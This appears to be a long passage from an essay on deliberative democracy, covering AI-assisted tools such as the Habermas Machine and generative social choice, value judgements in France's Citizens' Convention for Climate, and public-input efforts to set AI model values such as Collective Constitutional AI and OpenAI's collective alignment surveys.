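4. If enough of them say yes, the system draws an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

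Suppose one card on assisted dying is about respecting what a patient asks for, and another is about helping the patient find out what they really want. If 28 of 40 participants think that moving from the first to the second makes a person wiser, an arrow goes from the first card to the second. A card that many arrows lead to, directly or through other cards, counts as one of the wisest for that situation. It can rank first even if few people started with it, which an ordinary vote would not allow.

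In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89 per cent thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. This suggests that people can accept a result more easily when it builds on their values than when they are outvoted. But the participants were judging what advice a chatbot should give, and none of them had to live under a law based on the graph.

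Value cards keep more of people's reasons than votes do, and the arrows record a kind of argument. The method works best when one value improves on another. If freedom and the protection of life simply conflict, participants may not see moving from either value to the other as a growth in wisdom, so the graph has no arrow between them. The interview may also distort the views of people whose deepest commitment is a rule. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill may not recognise this belief in a list of things to attend to.

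### The Habermas Machine

Language models can also write new statements for people to judge. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) used a model to draft policy clauses from the Remesh statements that had the most support in whichever group supported them least. It scored each clause by multiplying that support by a measure of how strongly the statement implied the clause. If a statement had 60 per cent support and the measure was 0.8, the clause scored 0.48. Nobody had voted on the clause itself, so the score is not a measured level of public support.

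The Habermas Machine asks people to judge the new text. Google DeepMind built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. About five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
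2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. Its voting method prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
5. The participants rank a few of the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The program uses the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

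The choice of voting method in step 4 matters. Suppose the second model predicts these ratings out of 7 from five people:

| Draft | Predicted ratings | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

Draft A beats draft B by 3 to 2 when people's rankings are counted, but B has a better average rating and a better lowest rating. An earlier version of the system used averages and lowest ratings. Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that comparing how strongly different people feel is questionable and lets people gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid this, but the two people who hate draft A are counted as if they only slightly preferred B.

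The 2024 study involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was a group member whom the researchers had trained and promised a bonus for each winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced facilitator.

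The discussions also brought people closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of a group agreeing and disagreeing with a position, which is 0 if the group is evenly split and 100 if it is unanimous. The gap rose by about eight points on average. It did not change in 75 groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so reading other views was not enough. But groups moved similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that a good summary matters more than who writes it.

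To check whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions, the researchers used software that places texts on a line from agreement to disagreement. The average minority made up 29 per cent of its group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticisms seem to have helped. This measures only a statement's position on that line, so a statement could score well while omitting the minority's best argument. Participants' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

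The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation had recruited to match the UK population. It met online for three one-hour sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not move. The assembly had no expert speakers or fact-checking, so nobody can say whether such shifts reflect better understanding. The machine will also build a statement on a false belief if the whole group shares it.

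### Later tests and criticisms

Such a machine may win agreement by writing vague statements. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this on eight of the topics from the Habermas Machine experiments and on four Polis conversations. They had language models invent test cases and play readers with different outlooks, who judged whether a statement permitted each case. They counted a statement as more ambiguous the more these readers disagreed. A case scored 1 if the readers split evenly and 0.36 if nine in ten agreed.

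More ambiguous Polis statements did not win more support across groups. In the Habermas Machine data, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings, more lukewarm ones, and almost as many disagreements. Vagueness seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents. One weakness is the use of simulated readers, whose scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those of real people in the one set of texts where the researchers compared them.

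In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking the approval of thousands of people might lead to short statements that say very little. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. People could check each stage, but a view held by one person at every table might disappear at the first stage, even though 100 people share it.

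*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) also found that AI summaries can underrepresent minority views. It tested 18 language models on summarising public opinions. For each of two questions, it collected 1,000 opinions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. People who said yes were represented less well in the summaries than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for how AI changes people's lives. The gap almost vanished between randomly chosen groups of the same size, so small group size did not explain it. Summaries stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions.

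The gaps are small, and the scores come from a program that was trained on human ratings and matches them only moderately well. In addition, the models wrote ordinary summaries, without the Habermas Machine's simulated election. But in an assembly on tariffs, the people whose views the summary missed would have the most reason to check it.

Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant deliberation to be steered towards consensus, and that doing so may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views through discussion. Palomo Hernández adds that the machine's target, training data and voting method each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had already argued that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, so people may endorse it as a fair account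 of a disagreement. This is a reasonable defence of the machine as a drafting tool, but it is less convincing if a government treats a high rating as consent to a policy.

Using AI may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of it. If sceptics stay away, an assembly that uses AI tools could have a skewed pool of volunteers from the start.

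### Several statements instead of one

Fish and colleagues avoid the search for consensus by producing a slate, a short set of statements that may contradict each other. Their approach, generative social choice, uses a language model for two jobs. It predicts how well a statement would represent a particular person, and it writes new statements to suit a particular group. For 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people:

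1. The model looks for a statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible, judged by the rating of the 20th most satisfied person.
2. The program assigns the statement to the 20 people who are predicted to like it most, and sets them aside.
3. It repeats these steps with the remaining people until it has five statements.

If the model does both jobs perfectly, the slate carries a mathematical guarantee that whenever at least 20 people would all rate some possible statement 6 or higher, at least one of them is given a statement that they rate 6 or higher. The same holds for any other rating, and for every statement that anyone could write, including ones no participant thought of. A like-minded minority of 20 can therefore count on a place in the slate, but a minority of ten cannot.

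Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy. They collected the views of 100 Americans, produced five statements and asked another 100 people to rate them. The researchers then divided the second group equally among the statements, and 84 people said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than well represented. This is an impressive result on such a divisive subject, but the task was easier than the Habermas Machine's because nobody had to accept a statement written for the other side.

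Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. Their version also limits the total number of words and divides them among views in proportion to support. If nine people in ten hold one view, statements of that view get nine-tenths of the space, whereas a list with one equally long statement per side would make the two views look equally common. The new program, PROSE, beat four simpler methods on sets of drug reviews and Polis comments, but the reviewers never saw the slates, so the comparison relied on predictions of what they would think.

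A slate of statements describes public opinion well but does not determine policy. An assembly that received five statements on abortion would still have to choose a law.

### Values that resist a common scale

Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common scale can measure both. Suppose a member cannot say whether the safer law X or the freer law Y is better, and still cannot choose when X's safety score rises from 9 to 9.5. She does not consider the laws exactly equal, because then even a small improvement to X should have made her prefer it.

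A range of weights describes this member better than any single weight. At a weight of one half, the two laws tie before the improvement and X wins after it. But if she considers every weight on safety from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable, Y wins at one end of the range and X at the other, both before and after the improvement. Deliberative mapping could record this as an open question. Under a procedure that requires one number from everyone, she would have to pick a weight, which would then be recorded as her opinion.

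Some people can compare two values but refuse to trade one for the other. A very high weight on life cannot represent the view of a member who believes that doctors must never kill, because even a weight of 0.99 would allow a large gain in freedom to outweigh a small enough loss of life. Organisers can instead treat her view as a constraint that rules out some laws before the scoring starts, but this gives her a veto over people who reject the constraint.

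The other methods don't give her a veto, but they lose information about her refusal. A model that learns from forced choices will assign a finite weight to something she wouldn't trade for anything. Polis stores her "disagree" the same way as a mild doubt, and the Habermas Machine predicts which draft she would find least bad. Generative social choice comes closest to recording her position as she would put it, provided enough people share that position for it to get a statement.

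Reasons also allow people to change their minds, but a vote count leaves them out, and a language model may drop them when it summarises written opinions. Flanigan and Volić warn against collecting free text, asking a model to summarise it and treating the result as a democratic judgment. It seems safer to use these tools early on, to show members where they disagree and why, and then have the members vote on a text they have edited themselves.

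## Whether built-in value judgements can be made visible and challenged

Organisers usually settle an assembly's rules, and the value judgements built into them, before any member arrives. A common answer is that they should be open about these choices. This can mean disclosure, where they publish the choices, or explanation, where they also give their reasons and describe the effects. Neither guarantees contestability, which requires that affected people can get the choices changed.

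France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows how organisers can disclose their selection method without explaining the choices behind it. President Macron called the convention after the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax on fuel. It brought together 150 people between October 2019 and June 2020. The organisers set quotas for sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of area, but none for attitudes to climate change. The convention's website described how they had selected members, but listing the six quotas does not explain why there was none for attitudes.

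Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020) later explained the lack of an attitude quota in *Citizen's Climate Convention*, published that December. Thierry Pech had co-chaired the committee that steered the convention, and Clara Pisani-Ferry had advised him. They point out that a quota would have forced organisers to choose a poll to match, and argue that the French were not so divided over climate change that a balanced panel required one. They report that, without the quota, 45 per cent of members rated the importance of environmental protection 10 out of 10, compared with 25 per cent of the public. The gap was much smaller on whether climate change would have extremely painful consequences (76 and 71 per cent). Pech and Pisani-Ferry now recommend taking attitudes into account.

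This explanation is good, but it came more than five months after the members cast their final votes, so nobody could use it to change the panel. Even if the committee had published its reasons before recruitment, a critic would still have needed someone with both the power to add a quota and a reason to listen.

### How organisers steered the climate convention

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe set the question, asking for measures that would cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The question took the target as given and left out how France should adapt to a warmer climate. Philippe also chose the co-chairs of the governance committee, Pech and the former climate negotiator Laurence Tubiana, who then appointed most of its other members.

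The committee divided the work into five themes: housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, consider this perhaps the committee's most important intervention. The themes covered energy use, so nuclear power and other supply questions got little attention. The study draws on observations by 30 social scientists, at least 20 of whom attended each session.

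Nearly 130 outside speakers addressed the members. Giraudet and colleagues found that the committee did not always say why it had invited a speaker or distinguish academic experts from advocates. Members asked for particular speakers several times without success. Experts on the same subject typically took turns and could not question each other's evidence. Pech and Pisani-Ferry, by contrast, count 23 hearings that presented two or three opposing views. Both accounts could be right, since members can hear opposing views without anyone testing them.

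The two accounts also differ on neutrality. Pech and Pisani-Ferry write that the rules rigorously separated the organisers from the members' deliberations. The observers saw a co-chair intervene as an expert. They also saw some committee members give their own opinions on measures, as did one of the convention's guarantors, whose role was to ensure impartiality. The observers had less reason to defend the committee, although Jean-Michel Fourniau, who co-wrote their study, had sat on it.

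Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without filter", which required text close to finished law, so six lawyers turned the members' ideas into legal drafts. Members could reject any draft that departed from what they meant, and the 460-page final report includes their original wording alongside the drafts they accepted. Readers can therefore see what the lawyers changed, but not the earlier conversations, in which the observers sometimes saw experts push for a measure or dismiss one. Facilitators stepped in only some of the time.

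In June 2020 the members voted on 150 proposals, which the organisers had grouped into 44 blocks of one to 13 proposals each. A block needed a simple majority to pass. Members learned the voting rules only a few hours beforehand, and many objected that they wanted to vote on each measure separately, but the block votes went ahead. Members rejected one block, a plan to cut the working week from 35 to 28 hours. The block on lower motorway speed limits got 60 per cent, and every other block got at least 85 per cent.

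Voting in blocks can produce figures like these even when members disagree. Suppose a block contains nine measures that everyone supports and one that 60 per cent oppose. If the opponents would rather accept that measure than lose the other nine, the block passes unanimously. Members could not have removed such a measure earlier by amendment, because the organisers did not admit amendments that would delete a whole proposal. Pech and Pisani-Ferry suggest other reasons for the high scores. Some members may have meant by a yes vote only that parliament should consider a measure, and others may have trusted the group that had worked on it. Each member had helped to draft only about a fifth of the measures.

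### How much the members resisted

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers strongly framed the work but that members kept full responsibility for the result. Their best evidence is what happened to the carbon tax, which the committee had planned to put on the agenda. In a survey at the first session, 72 of 136 respondents supported raising it. At the second session, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion with economists, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures on the tax. The convention dropped the subject. One of the protesters cited a question in the researchers' survey as proof of a hidden agenda. The researchers, who had not piloted the survey, accepted that a few questions could seem biased and reworded them.

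Members' measures on home renovation strongly reflected experts' views, but their measures on speed limits and the food industry were fairly far from what most experts had suggested.

This is convincing evidence that the organisers did not control the members, but weaker evidence about influence that members did not notice. They could rebel against the carbon tax because it was on the agenda. Nuclear power was not on it, so they had no discussion of it to interrupt.

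### Four premises

The case for openness about value judgements usually runs like this:

1. Every assembly design embeds value judgements.
2. People can identify these judgements.
3. Stating them lets people challenge them.
4. Challenge makes the result more legitimate.

So organisers who state their value judgements make their assemblies more legitimate.

**Every assembly design embeds value judgements.** Philosophers of science have argued over a similar claim about expert advice. Heather Douglas argues that scientists cannot avoid value judgements by sticking to the evidence, because evidence is never conclusive and someone has to decide how much is enough. In one of her examples, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats disagreed over which slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours could lead to needless regulation, while dismissing them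 could harm people's health, and deciding which mistake is worse requires a value judgement. Douglas thinks values may affect how much proof a scientist demands but must not take the place of evidence, so scientists may not reject a finding because they dislike it.

Assembly organisers must also decide which errors to risk. As Spada and Peixoto put it, a panel's acceptable margin of error is a political choice rather than a statistical one.

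The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to an earlier version of the argument about science by saying that researchers can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Organisers of a deliberative poll do something similar when they publish percentages without setting a threshold, but they still have to choose the questions and the number of participants. The first premise therefore seems true, though some of the judgements matter very little. If the climate convention had required 80 per cent support instead of a simple majority, only two more of its 150 proposals would have failed.

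**People can identify the value judgements.** Kevin Elliott, another philosopher of science, accepts that values shape research and asks when they do so legitimately. In *A Tapestry of Values* (2017), he says that scientists should be open about their values and discuss them with other interested people, and that those values should reflect widely shared social and ethical priorities. But people cannot be open about a choice they can't explain or don't know they have made. For example, Pech and Pisani-Ferry say that the origin of the figure of 150 members is unclear. Shortly before Macron's announcement, the press had reported a plan for 300.

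A judgement is easiest to spot when another assembly has chosen differently. The lack of an attitude quota stands out because Climate Assembly UK had one. A choice that every organiser makes the same way is much harder to notice. Organisers could help by publishing the options they considered and rejected, but this would work for only some judgements.

**Stating built-in value judgements lets people challenge them.** Members of the climate convention knew the voting rules and objected to them, but too late to have any effect. Members also objected to a sixth working group, which the committee had set up to handle subjects that cut across the five themes, such as finance and the constitution. It took some of the most active members away from their own groups, and other members complained. The committee abolished it after the fourth session. Those members had complained while there was still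 time to reorganise the work, and the committee needed their cooperation.

People outside the convention had no such leverage. They sent about 3,400 contributions through its website, but the members already had too much to read and made little use of them. Disclosing a choice therefore leads to challenge only if people hear of it in time and someone with the power to change it has a reason to respond.

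The claim that challenging built-in value judgements makes an assembly's result more legitimate could mean that people become more willing to accept the result, or that it deserves their acceptance more. There is some evidence against the first reading. In a 2017 experiment, Elliott and three colleagues found that a scientist who acknowledged their values could seem less credible to the public, although the effect depended on whether people shared those values and on what the scientist concluded. Germann's Irish respondents also rated panels lower for small imbalances, so organisers who publish figures showing these imbalances may lose support. That is a poor reason for secrecy, because trust is not worth much if it depends on people not knowing how an assembly works.

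Whether a challenge makes a result more deserving of support depends on who makes it. A few members got the carbon tax dropped from the agenda when at least half of the survey's respondents had supported raising it. By the final session, 57 per cent of the 105 members voting wanted to wait five years before discussing an increase. The protesters may have anticipated the majority's view, but the convention had by then gone eight months without debating the tax, so the protest may also have influenced the vote. When a few members object to an agenda item, it seems fairer to put the objection to a secret vote of all members than to give way to whoever is most willing to interrupt.

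### Who decides who decides

The fourth premise also raises the question of who is entitled to object. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Someone has to settle who belongs to a group before the group can decide anything democratically. A popular answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this can be circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what it decides depends on who is in it. For example, an assembly that raises fuel taxes affects motorists, while one that restricts flights affects a different set of people.

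Goodin's solution was to include everyone that any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a say on nearly everything. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the narrower principle of including only people who are actually affected. For climate policy, even this principle would include many people outside France, and no committee could hear appeals from all of them.

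A related problem arises if an assembly's result is legitimate only when a legitimate body approved its rules. That body's own rules would need approval from another legitimate body, and so on without end, so no assembly could meet this standard. Adding an appeal panel would not help, because its rules would need approval too.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reject the standard. They imagine a monarch who, just before handing power to the people, lays down a rule giving everyone a fair and equal opportunity to argue their case. The people then discuss a question and vote unanimously. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson consider this decision democratic, although no one voted on the rule and a vote might even have defeated it. They add that if every rule had to come from an earlier democratic decision, no decision anywhere could be democratic,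 since every country has an undemocratic past.

This reply refutes the demand for an unbroken chain of approval. But the example is persuasive partly because the monarch's rule is fair. If the monarch had also picked the speakers, the people's vote would look much less democratic. An assembly can be legitimate even if a prime minister chose the co-chairs of its steering committee, but the committee's rules then have to be defensible on their own merits.

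*Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that no general principle settles who should take part in a decision, because the answer depends on the circumstances and on what the practice is for. Job candidates are among the people most affected by a hiring decision, but giving them a vote on it would be absurd. The chapter suggests that people's interests often matter more to how a decision is made than to who makes it. For an assembly, this would mean that affected outsiders are owed a hearing and a reasoned answer, but not necessarily a vote on the quotas.

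In *Deliberative Democracy and Non-Majoritarian Decision-Making*, the political scientist Claudia Landwehr (2014) proposes making the design of institutions itself more democratic through meta-deliberation, or deliberation about how to decide. Someone would have to design that deliberation too, which leads to a regress. But the regress is much less damaging if people can revise rules later than if every rule needs approval before anyone may use it. Parliaments, for example, regularly amend the election laws under which their members won their seats.

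A weaker form of the fourth premise holds. If affected people had a real chance to change an unfair rule, they have one fewer reason to reject the result. They may still have other reasons, such as Lafont's objection to deferring to a panel's majority.

### Remedies and their costs

**Publishing quotas with reasons** takes little more than staff time, provided organisers do it before recruitment and leave a few weeks for comments. The evidence that it helps is thin. At the climate convention, writing out the reasons for a quota led organisers to recommend a different one, but the explanation came afterwards. A public lottery cannot replace published reasons, because it shows only that the draw followed the quotas.

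Rerunning a result under other rules also takes little work, and sometimes anyone can do it from the published figures. In April 2020, during the first coronavirus lockdown, the climate convention sent the government some of its unfinished proposals. Members voted 71 to 44 to make them public, but the motion failed because the committee had required more than 76 votes, a majority of the full membership. Only 110 to 120 members could take part in the remote meeting. The motion would have passed under a simple majority of those voting.

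A rerun is possible only if the ballots recorded enough detail. Anyone can test the June votes against a higher threshold, but the votes don't show which measures would have failed separately, because members voted only on blocks. Organisers who use weighted criteria can show the range of weights over which the winner stays the same. Members might have drafted or voted differently under another rule, so a rerun shows only how the count affected the result. Organisers should name the alternative rules beforehand, or the losing side can search for one that suits it.

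**Members' control of the agenda and witnesses.** The evidence here is more direct, since members of the climate convention got the carbon tax and the sixth working group removed. They also had two seats on the governance committee. A new man and woman, drawn by lot from volunteers, filled these seats in each interval between sessions. This gave many members a turn, but newcomers who serve for a few weeks are at a disadvantage beside 15 people who stay throughout. Longer terms would help, but would give a few members more influence than the rest.

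Members could also choose a fixed share of the speakers, and the organisers could publish any requests they refuse. The organisers would still need to invite some speakers themselves, because members may prefer people they already agree with. All this leaves less time for the subject, which is a serious drawback for an assembly that meets for only four days.

The climate convention had three independent guarantors, appointed by the presidents of the two houses of parliament and of CESE, which hosted it. They oversaw the votes, reported after each session and heard members' complaints. They cost little compared with the 6.7 million euros the convention spent. But the observers found that guarantors sometimes gave personal views, for instance in favour of a referendum on the proposals, and a guarantor who has taken a side is badly placed to judge complaints about that issue. Pech and Pisani-Ferry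 propose that France's highest courts appoint guarantors in future. This would make them more independent of the organisers but would not stop them from voicing opinions.

Running a second panel could reveal more than any other remedy, but Spada and Peixoto acknowledge that combining several panels is difficult and expensive. Repeating the climate convention would have brought the total cost to more than 13 million euros. If the same committee used the same five themes, the second panel would probably neglect nuclear power too. The second panel would need a different design to show how much the original design mattered. Even then, with only one panel per design, chance could explain a difference between their results.

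A small panel drawn by lot could instead review the question, quotas and witness list before the main assembly begins. East Belgium's permanent council already does part of this by choosing the topics. A review panel might need only a weekend or two, though its members would know much less about the subject than assembly members would by the end.

Pech and Pisani-Ferry want a law that lets people take an assembly's organisers, or the government that commissioned it, to court for breaching basic principles such as impartiality, transparency and access to varied information. France had no such law when the climate convention met, so the convention provides no evidence of how well one would work. A court can force organisers to act, which guarantors may be unable to do. But the convention's early sessions were three weeks apart, and few court cases finish that quickly. Judges are also better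 suited to deciding whether organisers followed their published rules than whether those rules were right. A judge who decides that a panel needs an attitude quota is making the same kind of value judgement that a committee would otherwise make. It might be sensible to allow a quick internal appeal during the assembly and reserve the courts for serious breaches.

Voters could also review an assembly's judgements in a referendum. Philippe had allowed members of the climate convention to recommend a referendum on their measures, subject to Macron's agreement, and prominent organisers encouraged them to do so. The members asked for referendums on constitutional changes, but the changes first needed parliament's approval and the referendums never took place. For ordinary laws, members rejected the idea by majorities of 60 to 80 per cent, although they had successfully challenged their own organisers'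 plans. Some dreaded having to campaign or expected people to vote for or against Macron, and others argued that the public was less informed than they were. In surveys of the public, more than 65 per cent of respondents supported each measure they were asked about as a referendum question.

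## Using public deliberation to set the values of AI models

When someone asks a chatbot for advice about an abortion, the answer depends partly on how the developer trained the model, and everyone else who asks gets much the same treatment. AI value alignment means making an AI system act on the values it should, which requires deciding whose values those are. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, using a procedure that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into a machine.

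A company that wants to use public deliberation to set a model's values has to decide, as the organisers of a citizens' assembly do, which public to ask, how to select people from it, how to record their values and how much agreement a principle needs. It also has to train the model to follow the resulting principles, and the model may not behave as their wording suggests.

The link between the words and the training is often a constitution, a written set of principles that a developer uses to train a model and judge its behaviour. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developed a method called Constitutional AI, which works roughly like this:

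1. The developer collects a large set of prompts, including some that invite harmful answers.
2. For each prompt, a grader model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as being less threatening.
3. These choices train a second model to score responses, and the developer trains the chatbot to give responses that score highly.

An older method of setting an AI model's values relies on ratings by hired workers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than those workers' opaque choices.

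### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input to technology, asked Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it produced the first language model trained on principles the public had chosen collectively.

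A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography. Its tools did not let the team balance the sample by race. Two questions screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. To take part, people had to have discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months.

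Huang and colleagues added this screen because people in pilot runs were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The team assumed it would not skew the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who had heard of ChatGPT had probably not talked about it in the past month, so the screen could have excluded most of the public.

Participants used Polis and had to cast 30 votes before adding their own statements. They wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The 38,252 votes cast were at most 14 per cent of the total there would have been if every participant had voted on all 275. Blair and colleagues found that rankings of this kind can shift considerably when so many votes are missing.

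Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score was its support in one group multiplied by its support in the other. The team had no natural cut-off, so it counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95. The lowest score included was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 per cent support in each group. The cut-off would have been higher if Anthropic's constitution had contained fewer ideas.

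Staff then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles. Staff made a judgement at each step from recruitment to testing:

| Step | What staff decided | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Ask a sample of US adults | Recruit through social media or groups such as Black in AI |
| Screening | Require familiarity with generative AI | Teach everyone about it first |
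| Platform | Use Polis | Use Remesh or All Our Ideas |
| Examples | Start with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles | Start with a different set |
| Moderation | Remove hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant and infeasible statements | Let participants judge relevance |
| Threshold | Match the 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution | Keep every statement and weight it by its score |
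| Duplicates | Merge them | Keep them, giving popular ideas more weight |
| Wording | Rewrite each statement by hand | Insert the original words into a fixed template |
| Training prompts | Reuse those for Anthropic's constitution | Write prompts to suit the public's principles |
| Balance | Give harmlessness less weight after early models proved annoying | Keep the original weight |
| Testing | Use standard tests of ability and bias | Test whether the model followed its principles |

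Some of these seemingly technical choices affect whose opinions count. If training uses every principle equally often, merging three statements against racism into one cuts their combined weight to about a third. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post from October 2023, acknowledges that keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better and that reusing training prompts was probably a mistake. These unusually frank admissions came after the model was finished, too late for participants to object.

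### What the public wanted and what the model did

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, on access for people with disabilities, and on what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

The two lists, printed side by side in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, differ in other ways too. Four of Anthropic's 58 principles concern people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, while none of the public's 75 does. Anthropic's last 15 principles deal mostly with threats to humanity and with an AI's desires, power or sense of identity. Only about three of the public's principles cover these subjects, including one about choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

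The method also filtered out disagreement about values. Participants proposed that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement won enough support across the two groups. The final list includes instructions to encourage the common good and to respect human autonomy, but does not rank them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

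Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows give Elo scores, as used in chess, based on people's choices between two models' responses. A gap of 22 points means people would prefer Anthropic's version on harmlessness about 53 per cent of the time. The 2023 blog post reported no significant difference in harmlessness, while the 2024 paper describes the gap as only just significant.

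The clearest difference was in social bias. The test uses questions that lack the information needed to answer them, to check whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with especially large improvements on disability and physical appearance. Its principle on disability may explain part of this. Repeated references to objectivity in a constitution probably also make a model more likely to say that it cannot tell, which improves its score on this test.

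In conversation, the public model explained the evidence that the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But on political opinion surveys, the public model refused more often, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of Americans across the political spectrum. People who want an objective chatbot may welcome this, but input from a cross-section of the public did not produce a model whose answers resembled the public's.

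These results come from one comparison of two models that are now obsolete. The trial's most lasting finding is that a company can recruit members of the public and use their input to train a model without measurably reducing the model's ability. The trial is much weaker evidence that the model did what the participants wanted, because nobody asked them afterwards.

### OpenAI's surveys and Meta's forums

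OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, funded similar experiments through a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. According to meaningalignment's *OpenAI x DFT*, OpenAI paid for the trial of the moral graph. OpenAI's later work concerned its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In early 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

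A larger exercise followed that August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own languages. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and gave reasons.

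OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched people's about 80 per cent of the time. That figure probably counts pairs of responses, in which case random rankings would have matched half the time. OpenAI notes that the model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Model Spec.

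Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports OpenAI's decisions on three of the proposed changes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put off that change.

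On political targeting, OpenAI reasonably argued that participants judged each prompt on its own, and that a single tailored message looks harmless compared with a campaign that sends out millions. But the company could have put that argument to the participants and asked them to rank the responses again. Without that step, outsiders cannot tell whether participants had overlooked a danger or disagreed with OpenAI about it.

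A follow-up in January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), recorded more of people's reasoning. It paired contested prompts with explicit criteria for a good response, drawn from the crowd's values. Scores based on these criteria predicted how people ranked responses that were new to the method. Researchers can read the criteria to see why a crowd preferred one response, which a ranking alone does not reveal.

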